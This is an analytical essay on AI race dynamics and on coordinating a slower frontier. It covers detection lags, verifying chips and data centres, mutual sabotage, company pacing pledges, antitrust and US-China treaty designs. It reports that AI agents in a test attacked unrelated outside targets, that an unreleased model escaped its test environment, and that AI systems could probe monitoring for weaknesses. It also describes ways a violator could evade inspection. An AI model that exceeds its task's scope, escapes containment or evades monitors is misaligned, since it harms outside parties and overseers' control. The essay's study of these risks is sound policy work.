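With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, r = 5 and λ = 0.8, pacing is worth 0.222. Secret racing is worth 0.208 if the rival notices immediately, and more the longer the rival takes to notice. It reaches 0.222 when L is about 0.2, so L* is about ten weeks if the unit of time is a year. A firm that went unnoticed for that long would gain a lead equal to five weeks of full-speed progress, which would keep its profits about 10% higher than in a level race.

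These numbers are only illustrative. A discount rate of 5 a year makes a dollar of profit next year worth less than a cent today. At a rate of 1.5, L* would be about ten months. Inspectors have proportionally less time when everything moves faster. If the original rates applied per decade, as in the earlier examples, L* would be two years instead of ten weeks.

The level of danger matters too:

| Hazard λ | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
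|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 2.5 weeks |
| 0.7 | 6 weeks |
| 0.8 | 10 weeks |
| 0.9 | 18 weeks |
| 1 or more | Any |

The limits of 0.5 and 1 are also the cutoffs in the model without a lag. At 1 or more, a firm wouldn't benefit from racing in secret even if its rival never found out. Faster detection matters only between the cutoffs, and even there both firms may still race.

A developer can use an unreleased model for its own research, and could lose control of it while doing so. A hidden model may therefore be both more valuable and more dangerous than in the example, which assumes that a model is harmless and useless until it is deployed.

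Slow news is also harmful when firms need to see each other stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never resume, so the first to stop is vulnerable until its rival notices. The rival's continued progress reduces its profits and prolongs the danger. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which two rational firms race forever and disaster is certain. No such equilibrium exists when each firm sees the other stop immediately. If news is fast enough, and a rival's progress always does at least some minimum harm, both firms eventually stop. They may overshoot the limit that applies under instant news, but the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as the delay does.

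### Finding data centres and chips

Large data centres are the easiest part of AI development to see. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, they need so much cooling that the equipment extends outside the buildings, and researchers at Epoch AI estimate a site's power use by counting the cooling units and fans in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge satellites reliable for detecting sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site of that size takes many months to build, so observers have a good chance of spotting it before it trains anything.

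Counting chips from outside still leaves large gaps. Epoch AI located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large, visible sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip is less useful to an inspector than knowing where it is. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

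Governments that signed an agreement would declare their sites, so inspectors would start with far more information than Epoch AI had. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, say that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. The remainder still matters because even a small percentage can be thousands of chips. *Introducing Plan A* says the proposal aims to make the United States confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips are at sites it can audit, and 1.5% of 1.12 million chips is about 17,000.

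New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a monitored site, and in the worst case governments could halt production.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would remain workable even if dangerous AI came to need much less computing power. The search for hidden sites would fail first, because a small site looks like an ordinary building, employs few people and leaves little paperwork, and there are far more buildings of that size to check. Their analysis covers only what is technically possible and leaves out consumer chips and legal and commercial obstacles.

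### Checking what known chips are doing

At a known data centre, inspectors have to establish that the owner's declared work is what it claims to be, and that the chips are doing nothing else. They also have to do so without copying the owner's models and data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, set out six largely independent ways to catch a violation:

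| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Neither side may trust the chip's maker, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Measurements such as power use show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did | Analysts need separate computers that both sides trust |
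| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies gather their own evidence | Other countries can't easily check it |

The three methods that rely on people could provide some assurance soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until engineers have substantially improved them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verification is probably feasible even at short notice, given enough political will, but that the vast majority of methods need years of research first.

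This research is still at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws during training, ordinary use of a model and work unrelated to AI, including cases where training was hidden inside declared use. That is a realistic kind of cheating, but a frontier data centre has many thousands of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far only a schematic design, that would record all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips so that inspectors could check it later.

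In principle these methods could be fast enough. Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so even a check that took a few weeks could expose one before it finished. Recognising such a project is harder. Analysts can currently use the pattern of computation to tell training from *inference*, the running of a finished model, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to separate. The distinction is also becoming less useful, because developers can increasingly make a model more capable by giving it more computing power while it runs. A party could also spread one training run over many sites, so that no single site looks large enough to be a violation.

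### Seeing progress inside a company

Algorithmic progress is the hardest thing to monitor. A better training method lets a developer build a more capable model with the same chips, so sensors and satellites would detect nothing unusual. The method may come from small experiments, and a few people can keep it secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning research that advances towards superintelligence and enforcing the ban through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. These methods might expose a programme with hundreds of researchers, but they become less reliable as AI agents take over the work, because fewer people then know enough to report it.

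Better algorithms also weaken every check on hardware. If training efficiency doubled each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,250 in three years. Its power use would fall from about 10 megawatts to about 1.25, well below the size that satellites can reliably find. An agreement that limits only computing power therefore allows more capable models every year.

Outsiders can measure how fast AI-driven research is going if a company lets them in, but so far this has been slow. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, slightly longer than L* in the example, and left wide uncertainty even though the company cooperated. Fudenberg and Koh suggest basing evaluators inside companies to reveal progress before deployment and so shorten the lag.

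If AI research begins to accelerate by itself, even a few days' delay in detecting a violation could be too long. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a violator might finish its burst of progress before anyone noticed. The violator might also have millions of AI systems, each as capable as a human expert, searching for weaknesses in the monitoring. Forethought suggests building AI systems worldwide that refuse this kind of work, though a violator that trains its own AI in secret could leave the refusal out.

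### Renewed racing and the loss of chips

Detection deters cheating only if a response follows, and governments may be reluctant to respond. A contributor to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* notes that the people in charge can explain away evidence of a violation. They have good reason to, since admitting the violation means either punishing a powerful rival or being seen not to.

Responding to a violation by racing again requires no court or treaty, but it is a weak punishment. In the worked example, an open race is worth only 6% less than pacing, so even a modest secret lead makes cheating worthwhile. Racing again also exposes the party that kept its word to the same danger as the violator.

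Cutting off a violator's chips does more. If the rival's discovery leads to both a race and an immediate cut of a quarter in the violator's top speed, L* rises from ten weeks to about seventeen. In practice the slowdown would come later, because chips already installed keep working when deliveries stop. Several of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would deal with this through remote kill switches or licences that a chip needs to keep running. Either would be most effective against a party that cannot make its own chips.

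### Mutual assured AI malfunction

States could also destroy a violator's lead directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this threat already restrains the major powers. They call it *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which fear of devastating retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other.

The argument begins with a state that is close to superintelligence. This state would endanger every other state if it lost control of the AI, and could dominate them if it kept control. Its rivals' survival is at risk either way, so they would rather disable the project than wait. Their means range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and, as a last resort, wider hostilities. A state that understands this will expect to lose its project before finishing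 it, and so has little reason to begin. One sufficiently alarmed rival is enough to deter it, even without a treaty.

Protecting the project would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Insiders and hackers could still reach it.

Tan's model of a launch race leaves out sabotage. In Tan's example, launching first is worth −30 and letting the rival launch is worth −50. A player that can stop the rival's launch and then hold back itself gets 0, minus any loss from the sabotage, so it prefers sabotage to launching if that loss is below 30. The threat of sabotage would also help deter secret racing. If rivals could wipe out a hidden lead as soon as they found it, before it had produced any benefit, cheating in Fudenberg and Koh's example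 would give a lower payoff than pacing at any detection lag.

Discovery might still come too late. Forethought warns that a violator could move its model and algorithmic insights elsewhere just before an attack destroyed its data centres, and so begin the next race well ahead. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* discusses making punishment faster by putting each country's data centres within the other's reach. For example, China's data centres would be in Canada and would run only while the United States kept sending them messages to continue.

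AI capability rises gradually, so there may be no single event that everyone recognises as a bid for dominance. A state might cross a rival's limit without knowing it, or stay just below the limit while steadily approaching superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that defining these limits is a hard political problem. They propose that states specify in advance which actions would bring which responses, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. How well this works depends on the quality of the inspections. It would be fairly easy to monitor a limit on the size of a data centre, but not a limit on how much research AI systems do.

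A state may escalate by answering an attack on its data centres with an attack of its own. In Tan's example, sabotage loses its whole advantage over launching first if it has a 30% chance of leading to a war as bad as an AI disaster. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states develop better cyberattacks, so that they rarely need missiles, and build data centres far from cities.

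Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects become very hard to hack or sabotage covertly, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. Such security may be some way off, since all the new American data centres are vulnerable to Chinese espionage, according to a report covered in Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. But they also want developers to protect their models from terrorists and thieves, and that protection will often hinder a rival's saboteurs too.

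If a state could develop superintelligence on many small sites, its rivals would have trouble finding enough of them to disable the project. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections by AI systems, which would examine code and commands on site and report only whether the owner was complying, to protect its secrets. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. The inspections could expose a dispersed project at sites the inspectors know about, but they would not find hidden sites or make the project easier to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose joint off-switches, which would make stopping it easier, but these too would cover only chips that their owners have declared.

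Mutual sabotage works best against a large, centralised project run by a state that is not far ahead of its rivals. Frontier AI today fits that description better than it would in a future where algorithms need much less computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but they see it as a reason for states to accept verification while it lasts.

### Why transparency can calm a race or speed it up

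In Fudenberg and Koh's model with a detection lag, seeing a rival's progress sooner helps sustain restraint. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The results differ mainly because teams in the second model choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other afterwards.

Suppose two teams know that they are level, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If both took every precaution, each would have an even chance of winning safely, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that cut its precautions by a tenth would be certain to win and have a 90% chance of doing so safely, raising its expected payoff to 0.9. The other team has the same incentive, and in equilibrium neither takes any precautions.

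If each team can see the other's precautions and match any cut before the race ends, a team that cuts by a tenth still has only an even chance of winning, and its AI is less safe, so its expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Full precautions can therefore last, even when each team knows its rival is close and would otherwise be tempted to cut corners.

Luck also affects how much a team gains by cutting safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the weaker side win sometimes, which makes such a cut less valuable. This is why public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge in their model. *Information in risky technology races* concludes that publishing capabilities seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages of development, but cautions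 against relying heavily on any one model.

Inspectors could do more good by reporting whether each party is keeping to the agreed pace than by publishing exactly how close each is to powerful AI. But they can't keep the parties' positions entirely secret, because a leader that is supposed to wait for its rival has to know roughly how far behind the rival is.

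## Coordination between competing companies

The leading American AI companies have so far relied mostly on public promises to restrain one another. The oldest is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

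### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader skimps on safety because the runner-up might overtake it by skimping more. This pressure disappears if the runner-up is sure to drop out. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. Without a promise from the runner-up to stop, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the race is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the runner-up. If the runner-up promises to stop and the leader trusts that promise, the leader takes every precaution, and the outcome is worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the runner-up.

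But a leader that takes every precaution is slow enough to overtake. The runner-up could now win with a safety level just under 0.8, which is worth almost 0.8 to it, while keeping its promise is worth 0.5. It gains by breaking the promise unless its enmity is 0.2 or less. The Charter's restriction to "value-aligned" projects therefore makes sense, because OpenAI would mind their success least. OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI, which amounts to an enmity of zero. A company with investors is unlikely to feel that way about its main competitor.

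The trigger is vague. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It doesn't specify who would estimate that chance or decide whether a rival's values are good enough, so OpenAI would presumably judge both. Several developers, including OpenAI, could meet the condition at once. A rival that wanted OpenAI to stop competing would also have reason to exaggerate its progress.

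OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. It is unclear whether the clause still applies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left it out of *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of the company's principles published in April 2026. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, the company's website still carried the Charter, including the clause, in June. In *Our principles*, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That describes a joint delay, after which OpenAI would still be competing.

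### The calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back an international effort to build technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated, but they did not ask for a pause. Their reason was that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no way to slow everyone down together.

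The statement did not bind any company, but its signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge matters in a stag hunt because a company will hold back only if it expects its rivals to do the same.

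The supporters also disagreed about whether the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who thinks the companies feel trapped in one. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denies that they are in one. He argues that the danger is now great enough for a laboratory to stop unilaterally, and that each one that stops makes it easier for the others to follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, Irving would be right about a leader when the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Below that cutoff, a firm that expects its rivals to race does better by racing too.

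Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as misaligned, could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

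1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support because of legal obstacles.
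3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. This order makes sense because a company can admit inspectors without losing much ground to a rival, and a later agreement on speed would need inspectors anyway. But the first step doesn't slow AI development by itself.

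Rival executives responded warmly to the essay. At a staff meeting at least a day before it appeared, Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that he then backed pacing in public and said the cost would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now develops AI, also responded favourably, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026).

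The companies found it harder to agree on anything specific. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) reports that a plan for OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's models had reached the contract stage and then collapsed. Altman later presented to his staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that getting every frontier developer to agree on one will be very difficult.

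### Evaluators and auditors

Anthropic carried out its first step in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

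OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and can ask them to delay publication.

METR, working inside both companies, could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing the other's secrets. The limits on publication matter because a delayed report means a breach takes longer to detect, and when the danger is moderate, restraint can survive only if breaches are detected quickly. Redactions can also do harm if they remove the evidence a rival most needs, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's study of the company's acceleration may have done.

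On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them on the same day.

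The accord has had deadlines since December 3. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to hire auditors a month before they know those standards. Audits could still make it easier to check compliance with a future agreement on the pace of AI development.

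### What a waiting period does

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

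Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes, optimistically, that once self-improvement takes off, AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. The table works out what each wait would do in that case:

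| Waiting period | Most generations possible in a year | Most delay over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | 6 | 12 months |
| 90 days | 4 | 18 months |

In September, Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research. The longer waits could provide about a year, but the one Anthropic chose is too short for that. The real delays would be shorter than those in the table, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. If a company already tests a model for two weeks before its researchers use it, a 14-day wait adds no delay.

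One advantage of a fixed wait is that it restricts fast progress much more than slow progress. A 14-day wait would lengthen a three-month cycle by about 15%, but it would triple the cycle if AI could build its successor in a week. Hammond expects a full loop to produce, every day, a leap that now takes three to six months. A 14-day wait would rule that out at a company that kept to it, but a rival without a wait could still go ahead, which is why Amodei wants a law.

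Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that the company would wait longer if its safety and security were not good enough by then. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay had helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues. This is a larger concession than the 14 days, and Anthropic made it in the month it went public.

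Such steps might spread without any agreement. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds those companies then become more interested in the practice. The effect is stronger if the company setting the example is in the lead, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. Competition for staff can probably spread practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report, but a company that copied a 90-day wait would give up months of research.

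### How much control the companies have offered to share

None of these pledges gives a rival, a government or the public a binding say over what a powerful AI does. Embedded evaluators can observe and report but cannot stop a launch. A waiting period delays the use of a model, but its owner still controls it completely. Under the Charter clause, OpenAI would have given up its own attempt and assisted another project, which would have kept sole control unless the two agreed otherwise.

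Altman's April principles come closest to calling for shared control. He wants the key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes, not only by AI laboratories, and he opposes leaving superintelligence in the hands of a few companies. But his main proposed remedy is wide access to AI, which gives users no vote on how OpenAI trains or changes the system. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also defended competition between companies, partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power.

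That is a fair objection to a joint venture between the two largest developers, and Critch and Krueger share the worry. But the reward for finishing first remains, and so does the temptation to race ahead when a slowdown ends. A company could reduce that temptation without merging, for example by giving an independent body a veto over a few decisions, such as removing a system's safeguards. Neither Amodei's plan nor OpenAI's proposals include such an offer.

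### The antitrust obstacle

American competition law makes some of this coordination risky. The Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down for its own reasons, and a government may order every company to slow down. But if two rivals promise each other to delay better products, customers can argue that they have lost the benefit of competition. Companies in a stag hunt therefore take a legal risk when they give each other the assurance they need to cooperate. If OpenAI had ever used its Charter clause, the "case-by-case" agreement to stop competing would have raised the same problem.

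Amodei asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*) and sought a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver to work on safety. On September 18, less than a week after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX. The subscribers claim that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

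The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including the remarks about a waiver, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one. But even a weak case can do harm if company lawyers tell executives to stop saying what they would do if their rivals slowed down.

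Few people outside the companies want to give them a general antitrust exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share safety research or agree on how to test models, since neither restricts what they sell. It would give much less protection to an agreement on how fast to improve their products.

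Hammond suggests using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. He would limit the protection to certain activities, including sharing safety practices, reporting incidents, funding independent evaluations and enforcing coordinated delays. The government's involvement would also partly answer the complaint that the companies were policing themselves. Legislation of the kind Amodei proposes would avoid the antitrust problem more completely, because companies would be obeying a legal speed limit rather than making an agreement with their competitors.

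### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Critics also suspect that the leading companies want to keep their lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slowing it. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Trent says more harshly that "frontier" sounds like statesmanship but works like a moat that keeps competitors out.

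Amodei's own argument gives the critics some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its place and its customers, and it can spend the extra time on products. Requirements for auditors and risk assessments also tend to favour large companies, because compliance takes up a larger share of a small developer's budget.

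A rule can be good even if the companies asking for it are self-interested. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms ask for regulation because it relieves each of them of the pressure to cut safety, and everyone else is safer as a result. Some kinds of pacing also wouldn't protect the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits at the safety threshold while its rivals catch up. Anthropic's waiting period likewise applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a similar rule for the whole industry would restrict only the companies in front. Amodei also opposes exempting a company from liability for harm just because it has complied with AI legislation, an exemption that an incumbent seeking protection would want.

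A rule's details are therefore a better guide to its effect on competition than the motives of whoever proposed it. A limit based on capability gives companies that are behind time to catch up, while a licence that only rich companies can afford keeps poorer ones out. Karpf's objection to self-regulation remains strong either way, because a company that sets its own limit can also relax it when a competitor gets close.

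### Whether the pledges changed the pace

Published capability scores show no slowdown so far. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, eight weeks after Amodei's first essay. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that it scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On November 17, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Fable 5.2's score.

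Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain takes a little over four months. This gain took between two and three months, since GPT-6 Astra came out around the beginning of September. Records come in jumps, so a single early one doesn't establish a new trend, but it gives no evidence that companies are holding back.

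The index can't show that the pledges failed, either. A large model takes months to train and test, so a company that releases one in November will have made most of the decisions behind it before September, when the pledges were made. Anthropic's postponed pretraining run would not have produced a model by November even on the original schedule. The index also covers models that evaluators can test, while the 14-day wait restricts what Anthropic does with a model inside the company. And nobody knows what the scores would have been without the pledges.

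A drop in the scores would have been just as hard to interpret, because a shortage of computing power can delay a model as effectively as a promise can. OpenAI had such a shortage in September, and Siddiqui reports that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan for that reason.

Measuring the work itself would be more informative. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August, before Amodei's essay, that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. But OpenAI's later reinforcement learning figures showed that extra training of other models had offset most of the drop. Embedded evaluators could publish similar figures for each company, such as the share of computing power used for capability research and the time between finishing a model and using it to build the next.

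## Coordination between states

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025, estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Both their draft and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* therefore start with a deal between Washington and Beijing and bring in other countries later. Another design is a project that several states own together, as they once owned the satellite operator Intelsat.

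| | Plan A | MIRI's draft | Jointly owned project |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader gets | A safer pace, in return for its lead | Assurance that nobody builds superintelligence, in return for its lead | The largest share of votes and income |
| The follower gets | Open research and time to catch up | Assurance that the leader has stopped | A smaller share, with a veto if the rules provide one |
| Everyone else gets | Access to AI and a share of the wealth, but hardly any vote | Security and access to permitted AI | A small vote each |
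| Who decides | Each state regulates its own companies, and the two powers bargain over disputes | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China | A board of members |
| What ends it | Collapse, or a handover to aligned AI around 2040 | A safe way to build superintelligence, perhaps decades away | Withdrawal, or seizure by the host country |

### Letting the follower catch up

Plan A, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the two governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Vice President JD Vance read the group's previous scenario, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

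In *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then locate existing chips and move them into data centres that both can audit. Companies keep training and selling models there, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause AI capabilities at the level of the most brilliant humans and put those AIs to work on alignment.

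Plan A also requires companies to publish how they train their models, so the United States gradually loses its lead. This resembles the pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader waits for its rival. Even after China catches up, small differences in growth rates could separate the two countries again. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would increase about ninefold in ten years. Plan A therefore caps each country's growth at 100% a year.

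The longer such a deal lasts, the more chips the parties have to race with if it fails. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a new race might begin with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Under Plan A, the parties would destroy every data centre built since the deal began, so neither could gain by complying until the stockpile of chips was large and then abandoning the deal.

The plan has a deadline partly because arms control agreements rarely last. *Introducing Plan A* cites New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until Russia suspended it in 2023. Another reason is that a covert project could use hidden chips to gain a decisive advantage, though the AI Futures Project estimates that this would take more than a decade with 1.5% of a country's computing power. In the story, governments hand final control over things like nuclear weapons to AIs they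 have shown to be aligned, while people continue to make ordinary policy. If nobody has solved alignment by the deadline, the pause can continue. *Introducing Plan A* gives a 5–20% chance that Plan A, or something like it, will happen, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does.

### Stopping short of superintelligence

MIRI's draft agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach the upper limit in roughly two to four weeks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that limit to train, so the ban would cover new models trained with far less computing power than today's best. People could keep using existing AI.

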